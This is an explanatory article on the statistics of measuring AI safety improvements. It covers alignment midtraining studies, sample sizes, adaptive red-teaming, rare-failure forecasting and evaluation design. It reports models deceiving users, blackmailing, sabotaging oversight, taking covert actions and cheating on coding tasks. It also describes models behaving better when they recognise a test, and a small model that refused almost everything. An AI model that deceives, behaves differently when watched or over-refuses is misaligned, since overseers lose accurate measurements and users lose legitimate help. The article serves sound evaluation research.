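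The researchers generated thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, but none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. The textbook questions therefore test whether the effect extends to situations the documents didn't specifically cover. Before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, the aligned documents lowered the harm rate from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. So the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions, although both sets have the same format and author.

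All of the models then went through the same post-training, which included more than 100,000 conversations about safety. With a system prompt that described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the harm rate on the article questions was then 34% for the baseline and 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. The gain shrank from 36 percentage points to 24 because post-training lowered the baseline's harm rate and barely changed the other model's.

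The baseline's 45% is also close to chance. A model that ignored the questions and always chose the first option would have a harm rate of 50%, since every question appears in both orders. The baseline had the strongest preference for one position of all the models, so some of its misaligned choices may reflect confusion. Other models of similar size had much lower harm rates without the added documents. With the same system prompt, the rate was 13% for OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 8% for its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B, so the same training could have lowered their rates by at most 13 and 8 percentage points.

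### The smaller gain

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents and another on the same amount of misaligned ones, and gave a third copy neither. All three then received supervised finetuning, which uses example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. This later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning, and included no safety training.

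On the questions from the first study, the model trained on aligned documents did best of the three and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in the first study, and all three models chose the aligned option much more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The researchers also ran seven chat tests covering behaviours such as deception, blackmail and sabotage of oversight. On five of them, the model trained on aligned documents and the model trained on misaligned documents had similar scores. The agentic tests measured whether a model would secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. The model trained on aligned documents did best on two of these tests and worst on another, and the three averages did not differ significantly.

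The contrast with the first study is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. The model that reached 9% was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents, spread throughout pretraining and midtraining. OpenAI used only the midtraining documents. Tice and colleagues also trained a model with aligned documents only in midtraining, about 500 million tokens. After post-training, its harm rate was 14% with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt and 24% without a system prompt, compared with 34% and 35% for the baseline. The scores OpenAI quotes from the first study are closest to those without a system prompt, so the gain OpenAI had to match was about 11 percentage points.

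### Three scales, three verdicts

Besides absolute and relative reductions, researchers can compare gains in log-odds. The odds of a harmful response are p/(1 − p), so a harm rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25, or one harmful response for every four harmless ones. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, and the fall in log-odds from p₀ to p₁ is

ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] − ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)]

The same fall in log-odds lowers the harm rate a lot when the rate starts near 50% and very little when it starts near zero. The table shows the first study's results for the article questions on all three scales.

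| When the model saw aligned documents | When and how the researchers tested it | Harm rate, baseline and trained model | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Before post-training | 44.7%, 9.2% | 35.5 points | 79% | 2.08 |
| Midtraining only | Before post-training | 44.7%, 6.0% | 38.7 points | 87% | 2.54 |
| Throughout | After, with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt | 33.5%, 9.3% | 24.2 points | 72% | 1.59 |
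| Midtraining only | After, with the same prompt | 33.5%, 13.8% | 19.7 points | 59% | 1.15 |
| Midtraining only | After, without a system prompt | 34.9%, 24.2% | 10.7 points | 31% | 0.52 |

OpenAI published its scores as charts, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but a hypothetical example shows how the comparison depends on the scale used. Suppose the documents lowered a more capable model's harm rate from 5% to 3%. The absolute gain would be 2 points, less than a fifth of the 10.7 points in the last row. The relative gain would be 40%, larger than the last row's 31%. The log-odds would fall by 0.53, almost exactly as much as in the last row.

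Another weakness of the relative scale is that the result depends on whether researchers count failures or successes. In the last row of the table, the share of aligned choices rises from 65.1% to 75.8%, a relative gain of 16%. In the invented example, it rises from 95% to 97%, a relative gain of 2%. The more capable model therefore gains more if researchers count misaligned choices, but much less if they count aligned ones. On the log-odds scale, switching from failures to successes changes only the sign of the change.

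Log-odds also suit the way a language model picks between two answers. The model scores each option, and the log-odds of choosing one over the other depend on the difference between the scores. If training shifts that difference by a fixed amount, it shifts the log-odds on that question by the same amount whatever the starting rate. But no one has shown that alignment training works this way, and OpenAI's models reasoned before they answered, which makes the link less direct. The overall harm rate also averages over thousands of questions, so even a fixed shift on each question wouldn't produce the same shift in the log-odds of the overall rate. A developer who wants to know how many harmful responses the training will prevent needs the absolute reduction instead.

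### Training in the harmful direction

A harm rate near its floor can still rise, so researchers can check for a floor effect by training a second model on misaligned documents. If the harm rate rises sharply after this training but barely falls after training on aligned documents, the documents do influence behavior, and the low baseline is probably hiding the benefit of the aligned ones. If neither set has much effect, a floor can't be the whole explanation.

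OpenAI's results are closer to the second pattern. Training on misaligned documents made the model worse on the multiple-choice questions, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. On most of the chat tests, the model trained on misaligned documents scored about as well as the one trained on aligned documents, and it never scored worse than the untreated model.

This check is less decisive than it seems, because a low starting rate can also make increases smaller. In the first study, misaligned documents in midtraining raised the harm rate after post-training from 34.9% to 44.6% when there was no system prompt. The table applies changes of the same size to a model with an assumed baseline of 5%.

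| Scale on which the effects stay the same | After aligned documents | After misaligned documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | impossible (below zero) | 14.7% | – |
| Relative | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 points |
| Log-odds | 3.0% | 7.3% | 4.3 points |

The gap between the two models was 20.4 points in the first study. If the effects stay the same in log-odds, the gap shrinks to 4.3 points at the lower baseline. Detecting a gap that small with 80% power takes about 420 prompts per model. One of OpenAI's chat tests had 150 questions, and with one answer to each, a test of that size would miss this gap about 60% of the time. We should therefore expect smaller differences on the shared questions even if the documents had acted just as strongly on both models.

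But compression can't reverse the order of two models. OpenAI found that the misaligned documents led to better behaviour than the aligned ones on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being, and compression can't explain that result. Both models did substantially better than the untreated one on this benchmark and on the blackmail test, so both tests had room to show improvement. The aligned documents did better than the misaligned ones only on the blackmail test.

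OpenAI suggests that documents about aligned or misaligned behaviour may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently in later training. It also raises the possibility that the documents help the model recognise when someone is testing it. In either case, researchers who used only an untreated model for comparison would have attributed gains to the aligned content that misaligned content could also produce.

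Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal at harm rates well above zero. Before post-training, a model that saw misaligned documents throughout pretraining and midtraining had a harm rate of 51%, against 45% for the baseline. After post-training, with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, its rate was 21%, against 34% for the baseline. A model that saw the misaligned documents only in midtraining stayed above the baseline, at 42%. Each study trained only one model per condition, so variation between training runs could account for some of these unexpected results.

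The two studies also don't show that alignment training adds little to a model that has already had a lot of safety training. OpenAI's models had received no safety training, yet they chose misaligned options less often than the small models, which had received some. The small models' safety examples were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic content, while the questions were about deception, power-seeking and similar conduct. The larger model's advantage must have come from something other than safety training, such as greater capability or the chance to reason before answering.

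### Whether later training overrode the documents

The first study also provides evidence that post-training can weaken the effect even when the baseline harm rate is high. Before post-training, aligned documents in midtraining lowered the harm rate from 45% to 6%. After post-training, the rate was 41% without the documents and 20% with them, using a system prompt that told the model it was an AI assistant, which was the closest match to the earlier test. The reduction in log-odds shrank from 2.54 to 1.01. A floor effect can't explain this, because the baseline model still chose the misaligned option on 41% of questions. The researchers attribute such setbacks to a mismatch between the documents and the safety examples in post-training.

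In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using an invented shipping business in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. They then finetuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew.

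When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the finetuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a test that only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

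Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a smaller Gemma model, the documents gave an uplift of 34% over a control model after supervised finetuning, but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, the documents had a moderate effect at first, which decreased slightly during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and still chose the cheapest crew.

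These experiments make it plausible that later training reduced the effect in OpenAI's model. However, Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the same kind of task they later tested, whereas OpenAI used it on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI's own results are mixed. On the multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned documents kept its score or lost only a little during reinforcement learning. On every chat test except blackmail, all three models improved, and OpenAI concludes that additional reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents did on tests unlike the documents.

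### Unfamiliar tests and too few documents

The documents also had less effect on tests that resembled them less. In OpenAI's study, the differences were clearest on the article questions, smaller on the textbook questions, inconsistent in chat and absent on average in the agentic tests. A floor effect would produce this pattern only if the tests least like the documents also had the least room for improvement. It seems unlikely that all of them did, since one chat test used production conversations chosen because they reliably elicited deception.

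Tice and colleagues had already seen signs of weak transfer. They added about 880 million tokens of fiction with kind and dependable AI characters, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, but it worked far less well than the documents about high-stakes decisions. They suggest that the large gain may be mainly due to the similarity between those documents and the test questions.

The shipping experiments compared rules that a model had practised with rules it had only read about. Baines and colleagues finetuned models on examples that applied five of the charter's seven clauses. The models then followed those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two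 clauses with general descriptions. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, the models followed the rules that the finetuning examples hadn't demonstrated less often as finetuning went on.

Other documents have transferred better. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training on documents about Claude's constitution (its statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs improved alignment on tests very unlike either. Another intervention reduced failures on a test of agents but not in separate automated audits, so it made misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules the models were supposed to follow, then gave them alignment finetuning. This substantially reduced misconduct by agents. Here the documents shape what a model learns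 from the later alignment training, a stage that OpenAI left out to isolate the effect of the documents.

OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens might be too few. The first study gives this explanation only limited support, because about 500 million tokens of aligned documents in midtraining had a large effect there, most of it early in that stage. Timing also mattered. Without a system prompt, the harm rate after post-training was 24% when the model saw the documents during midtraining and 15% when it saw them in a short extra stage afterward. A model that saw about eleven times as many documents, spread throughout pretraining and midtraining, did only slightly better, at 13%.

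A larger model that goes through much more reinforcement learning may need more documents, and OpenAI tried only one amount. But in the shipping experiments, which used 1 million to 1 billion tokens of midtraining, the content of the finetuning examples affected behaviour more than the number of documents did. The low baseline could explain much of the smaller gap on the shared multiple-choice questions, while weak transfer and the later training better explain the chat and agent results.

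### A gain that seemed largest in the smallest model

Differences in headroom can also mislead when one study applies the same method to several models. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, developed a method called Boundary Guidance for models whose responses pass through a safety classifier before they reach the user. The classifier estimates the probability, t, that a response is unsafe and blocks it if t is above 0.5. It is least reliable near that threshold, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to keep the model away from it. The reward for a response is

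u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a helpfulness score from another model. A clearly unsafe response also earns the second part of the reward, because the classifier can easily block it. GPT-4.1 then scored the output of the combined system for harmfulness. These are average scores instead of harm rates, so log-odds don't apply.

| Model | Harm score before | Harm score after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
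|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.09 | about 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 43% |

Ball and Haupt report the largest overall improvement in the smallest model, which also started with the highest harm score. This holds when helpfulness is counted along with harm, because that model's helpfulness rose the most. But its harm score fell less than the 7-billion-parameter model's in both absolute and relative terms. The Gemma model's harm score started at 0.07, so even a perfect method couldn't have matched the smallest model's reduction of 0.09.

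The researchers also caution that the smallest model may have improved by learning from the much larger model that scored helpfulness. When they removed the helpfulness score from the reward, the smallest model's harm score fell to 0.01, but its helpfulness dropped by about a third because it refused almost everything. The larger Qwen and Gemma models kept their helpfulness without that part of the reward. The smallest model's gain is therefore weak evidence of how much Boundary Guidance itself helps a less safe model.

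### A small increase from a high starting rate

In the study of context confusion, the models with higher starting harm rates changed less, the opposite of what a floor effect would predict. Bakman and colleagues finetuned four models on factual descriptions of risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, then asked them about human physical safety. The harm rate rose by about 6 percentage points in the two Llama models, which had started above 20%, and by about 11 points in the two Qwen models, which had started below 7%. The Llama increases were also smaller in relative terms and in log-odds, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the difference. A ceiling effect doesn't explain it either, since the highest rate after training was 31.4%.

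The choice of comparison model explains much more. The researchers also finetuned each model on data about gender-based selection or data sharing, then asked it the same physical safety questions. This unrelated finetuning considerably lowered the harm rate in the Llama models.

| Model | Original | After unrelated finetuning | After descriptions of risky acts | Increase over the original | Increase over unrelated finetuning |
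|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.8% | 18.2% to 20.9% | 31.4% | 5.6 points | 10.5 to 13.2 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.9% | 10.4% to 11.7% | 27.2% | 6.3 points | 15.5 to 16.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 6.3% to 6.7% | 18.3% | 11.4 points | 11.6 to 12.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.3% | 4.4% to 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.7 points | 10.3 to 12.6 points |

The Llama models learned about as much of the harmful behaviour as the Qwen models did, or more, when each is compared with models given similar finetuning on other subjects. They seem to have learned less only when compared with the original models. Finetuning seems to have generally improved the Llama models' answers about physical safety, while the descriptions of risky acts seem to have made them worse. The two unrelated datasets aren't neutral controls, because each teaches a behaviour of its own, but harm rates were lower with both. A study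 of safety finetuning on these Llama models that didn't include a comparison with unrelated finetuning could wrongly credit its data with a reduction of 5 to 10 points.

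## How can a test be made more sensitive, and what does that cost?

The more often the baseline fails, the fewer prompts an evaluator needs to detect an improvement. Evaluators can raise the number of failures by choosing harder prompts, attacking the model more skilfully, or starting from a less safe model. They can also learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely the model is to fail on it. All of these methods change what the harm rate measures, so a gain on the more sensitive test may not carry over to ordinary use.

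### Prompts chosen because a model failed on them

To test for deception in its study of alignment documents, OpenAI searched de-identified ChatGPT traffic for conversations in which a model reliably deceived the user when it regenerated the final reply. OpenAI then had another model write that reply and used a second model to check the tested model's reasoning for deception.

This kind of test needs fewer conversations because its baseline rate is high. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a similar test using realistic conversations in which a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. Training against deception lowered the rate of deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. By the sample-size formula, detecting that drop takes about 90 conversations per model, compared with 4,670 for a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

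But prompts chosen for past failures can be a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such prompts with a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. They cut each sampled conversation off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They then used both methods to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The representative sample predicted the right direction in 12 of them and the selected prompts in 7, which is about what guessing would achieve. The gap between the methods is only suggestive, because with so few cases an exact paired test gives a p-value of at least 0.06.

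Tests on representative conversations are less sensitive, because failures in them are rare. In about 35 of every 100,000 replies after its release, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 134,000 replies per model. The forecast for this behaviour was also 21 times too low, which Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

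One suggested compromise for rare failures is to oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations are risky and draw a harmful reply half the time, while the rest never do, so the overall harm rate is 0.5%. In a random sample of 2,000 conversations, only about 20 would be risky, and the standard error would be 0.16 percentage points. If the evaluator instead tests 1,000 risky and 1,000 ordinary conversations and weights the two groups' harm rates at 1% and 99%, the standard error falls to 0.016 points.

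That tenfold gain depends on the ordinary conversations being safe. They make up 99% of the traffic, and finding no failures in 1,000 of them is still consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.3%. The evaluator also has to know what share of real conversations is risky.

### Why an unchanged model can seem 99% better

Selecting prompts because the model failed on them can also make finetuning look effective when it isn't. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 prompts, each with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response. About 100 will draw one, and the evaluator keeps those as a hard test set. The recorded harm rate on this set is 100%, but if the same model answers the prompts again, only about one response will be harmful. If the evaluator had finetuned the model in between, the training would seem to have removed about 99% of the failures even if it had no effect.

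Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme result that was partly due to chance will usually be closer to the average the next time. How much closer depends on how consistently the same prompts fail. If 2% of the prompts fail half the time and the others never fail, about 100 of the 10,000 prompts will fail on the first run, as before. About 50 of those will fail on the second, so an unchanged model will seem 50% better instead of 99%.

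Keeping only prompts that fail repeatedly reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the evaluator runs every prompt five times and keeps those that fail at least four times. This excludes almost every prompt with a 1% failure rate. But a prompt that fails half the time can be kept by luck. On average, such prompts will have failed in 83% of the runs used to select them, but they will fail in only 50% of new runs.

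The remedy is to discard the answers used for selection and collect new ones from both the baseline and the finetuned model. OpenAI did this in its deception test, where every model it compared wrote a new reply to each conversation.

Resampling doesn't help if the prompts are harder for the baseline than for other models. Suppose two models each fail every time on 100 of 10,000 prompts, but only 30 of those prompts are the same. The models are equally safe overall, but on the 100 prompts that the baseline fails, the baseline has a harm rate of 100% and the other model has a rate of 30%, no matter how often the evaluator repeats the test. Using the 170 prompts that at least one of the models fails would treat both models equally, as would choosing prompts with a third, unrelated model. Either way, the evaluator should collect new answers for the comparison.

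### Audits with simulated users

Evaluators can also draw out failures by giving the model more chances to misbehave. In *Petri*, an open-source tool developed by Anthropic, an automated auditor talks to a model over many turns, playing the users and simulating the tools. Petri then scores the model's behaviour. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

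Each audit starts from a seed, a short description of the scenario to explore. In the tests for Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran the same 181 seeds once, giving 362 conversations per tested model. Three judge models scored every conversation, for 1,086 scores in total. The extra judges reduce grading error but don't add conversations. Even if the seeds are unrelated to each other, the two conversations from each seed are related, so the effective sample size is between 181 and 362.

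The absolute scores depend largely on the choice of seeds. If 20 of the 181 seeds can elicit deception and the model deceives the user in half of those, its deception rate is 5.5%. Adding 20 more seeds of the same kind would raise the rate to 10% without any change in the model. Anthropic says the share of seeds that could elicit a given behaviour is largely arbitrary and recommends reading the scores as comparisons between models.

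Anthropic also advises people who write seeds to try them on several models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. Choosing seeds that make an older model fail also avoids biasing the comparison between the baseline and its finetuned version, unless one of them shares more of the older model's weaknesses.

Varying the scenarios can reveal failures that a familiar test no longer shows. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, in which earlier models had taken harmful actions. When its researchers later used Petri to test a broader range of simulated deployments, they still found concerning behaviour.

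### Attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers may succeed where a fixed list of prompts fails. But as Kaur explains, an attack is informative only if it succeeds more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. If it succeeds on 90% of both, the evaluator can't tell from the result which kind of model they have.

Let q₁ be the probability that an attack succeeds on an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds on an acceptably safe one. If n independent attacks all fail, the likelihood ratio is

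Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

This is the formula for a clean result, with the attack's success rates in place of the harm rates. The table uses Kaur's hypothetical rates. A lower likelihood ratio is stronger evidence that the model is safe.

| Test in which nothing succeeds | Success on an unsafe model | Success on a safe model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.77 |
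| One attack that separates the models well | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| One attack that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| Five attacks that separate them poorly | 90% | 85% | 0.13 |

One failed attack of the better kind provides more evidence than five failed attacks of the other kind, even though both kinds succeed equally often on unsafe models. One such failure provides about as much evidence as getting no harmful responses to 4,400 fixed prompts.

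The calculation treats a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. If an expert sends 100 messages and bases each one on the model's previous answers, the messages aren't independent, so counting them as 100 trials would greatly overstate the evidence. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different attacker or random seed and carry nothing over from the first campaign.

The evaluator also has to estimate both success rates. Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, a reference model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Developers often build such models but rarely report how often their attacks succeed on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptably safe.

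Running only a few campaigns gives a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against the unsafe model and one of ten against the safe one. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 60% to 98% and 2% to 40%. If the true rates lie within these intervals, the likelihood ratio for one failed campaign could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.68.

The same reasoning applies to measuring a gain from finetuning. If a type of campaign succeeds 90% of the time before training and 45% afterwards, the sample-size formula gives only 13 campaigns per model, and an exact test needs a few more. But an attack that defeats both versions nearly every time would hide the improvement, as would a test so easy that both versions almost never fail.

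A harm rate measured under attack also can't be used as the rate in ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an automated search for harmful prompts can find failures too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss common failures by searching for the wrong kind of prompt.

### Measuring the probability of a failure

A yes-or-no label discards information. A prompt that draws a harmful response once in three answers and one that does so once in a thousand will usually both get the label "harmless" on a single try. Jones and colleagues instead measure a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to it shows the undesired behaviour. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each of them once, the probability of at least one failure is

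1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Knowing the probability that each prompt draws a harmful answer can make a small gain much easier to detect. Suppose 2% of prompts are risky and draw a harmful answer 50% of the time, while the rest never do. If finetuning lowers that 50% to 25%, the overall harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. A paired test with one answer per prompt would require about 3,140 prompts to detect this with 80% power. If the evaluator knew every prompt's probability before and after finetuning, about 395 prompts would be enough, because about eight of them would be risky and every risky one would show a drop.

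Using probabilities no longer saves work if the evaluator has to estimate them by sampling many answers. Collecting 100 answers to each of 395 prompts takes 39,500 answers per model, far more than the yes-or-no test needs. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's predictions without generating any answers.

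That measure covers only one wording of the harmful answer. Finetuning could make the model less likely to use that wording but just as likely to give the same information in other words. Very small probabilities can also change greatly without any practical effect. A fall from one in a billion to one in a trillion is a thousandfold improvement, but a million conversations would probably contain no failures at either rate.

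### Extrapolating to the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues developed the measure to forecast failures that a small test would probably miss. In a large deployment, much of the risk can come from a few prompts with unusually high elicitation probabilities. The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases.

The forecasting method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to a larger number of prompts.

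To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous 0.1% have probabilities of at least 0.1%. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here 0.75. The forecast is then about 0.6% for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

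The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

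Some of the other forecasts must have missed by far more, because the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of harmful information. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were right in three-quarters of cases about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

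These forecasts help a developer judge whether a rare failure is likely to appear at scale. They are too imprecise to measure a modest gain from finetuning, since an estimate that may be off by a factor of ten can't show whether a risk has halved. They also assume that future prompts will resemble those in the test, but real attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

Researchers have since looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare answer with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. It uses importance sampling, in which a less safe "proposal model" generates the answers. The evaluator weights each harmful answer by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal model. An answer that is 5,000 times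 as likely to come from the proposal model as from the target model counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

The main weakness is that the estimate depends on the choice of proposal model. If the proposal model hardly ever gives a kind of harmful answer that the target model gives, the estimate will usually be too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes proposal models built with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes.

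*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It starts many answers with the original model and periodically shifts computing effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to become harmful. When a method of this kind copies one of these answers, it divides the answer's weight among the copies, so the extra attempts don't inflate the estimate. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary repeated sampling gives.

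### Starting from a less safe model

Researchers can also create room for improvement by raising the baseline harm rate. Finetuning a model for an ordinary task often weakens its safety, and many studies measure how well a method restores it. The harm rate can fall by a very large amount, but most of that drop may only reverse the increase caused by the task finetuning.

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama and Qwen models on ordinary tasks such as answering questions and classifying news. Average harm rates on three sets of harmful prompts rose from 0.2–4.7% to 19–31%. They then attached a small side network to each finetuned model. This network reads the model's internal signals and triggers a refusal if it estimates that a prompt is harmful. With this network, the harm rate fell below 1% for every finetuned model.

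The table shows averages over 12 finetuned versions of each model. The last two columns, calculated from Aliev and colleagues' results, split the total reduction into the part that restores the original harm rate and the part that goes below it.

| Model and test | Original | Finetuned | With HyperSafe | Damage undone | Reduction below the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% | 18.4 points | 3.9 points |
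| Llama, AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 23.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Llama, HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% | 18.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Qwen, BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% | 15.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Qwen, AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 18.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Qwen, HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% | 26.1 points | 4.6 points |

On AdvBench, about 34 prompts would be enough to show that HyperSafe made the average finetuned Llama model safer. Showing that the resulting model was safer than the original would take about 4,000 prompts, because the original Llama model gave only one harmful response to AdvBench's 520 prompts. The original Qwen model gave three, but six would be needed for a significant difference from zero.

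On the other two tests, the harm rate with HyperSafe was clearly lower than the original model's. But this compares a finetuned model that has a filter with an original model that has none. To learn whether HyperSafe can improve a model that is already fairly safe, researchers would have to test the original model with and without a side network attached.

Damage from finetuning may also be easier to remove than the original model's failures. Aliev and colleagues also tested an earlier method that finetunes the damaged model on a single safety example. It cut the Llama models' average harm rate on AdvBench from 23.3% to 0.4%, but their average accuracy on the finetuned tasks fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. If one example can undo most of the damage, repairing it is weak evidence that a method can remove the original model's last few failures.

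HyperSafe had a much smaller effect on accuracy, which fell by less than one point on average, but by 3.5 points for the Llama model trained to classify news and 3.4 points for one trained on general instructions. The side network may have caused these drops by refusing some harmless prompts, so a study of this kind should count those refusals separately.

### Models that recognise a test

Harder and more elaborate tests can be recognisable as tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. If training makes a model better at recognising tests, its measured harm rate can fall even though its behaviour outside tests stays the same.

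Suppose a model responds harmfully in 1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it recognises 40% of the test cases, its measured harm rate is 12.4%. If finetuning raises that share to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 4.8%, an apparent reduction of 61%. In real use, where the model rarely mistakes a request for a test, its harm rate would still be close to 20%.

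This concern complicates one of the largest published gains. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and apply written rules against deception. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a relative reduction of about 97% for both.

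On the realistic chat conversations described earlier, the same kind of training reduced deception by only 55%. OpenAI cautions that the two results aren't directly comparable because the tests used different methods. It also found that the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested, which could explain part of the larger gain.

The researchers tested whether recognising a test affected the models' behaviour by editing their written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when thoughts about being tested were removed and less common when they were added. Recognition therefore caused at least some of the good behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% it explains. Capabilities training also made models more aware of tests, so the problem isn't limited to safety finetuning.

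Most tests are easy for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the cases in each traditional test as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to recognise the tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2 raised the possibility in its reasoning in 26.8% of cases designed to detect scheming, 1.2% of cases designed to detect cheating, and 0.018% of real conversations. Counting such remarks is an imperfect measure of whether a model suspects a test. In a separate study, OpenAI found some models' reasoning about oversight so convoluted that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were in an alignment test.

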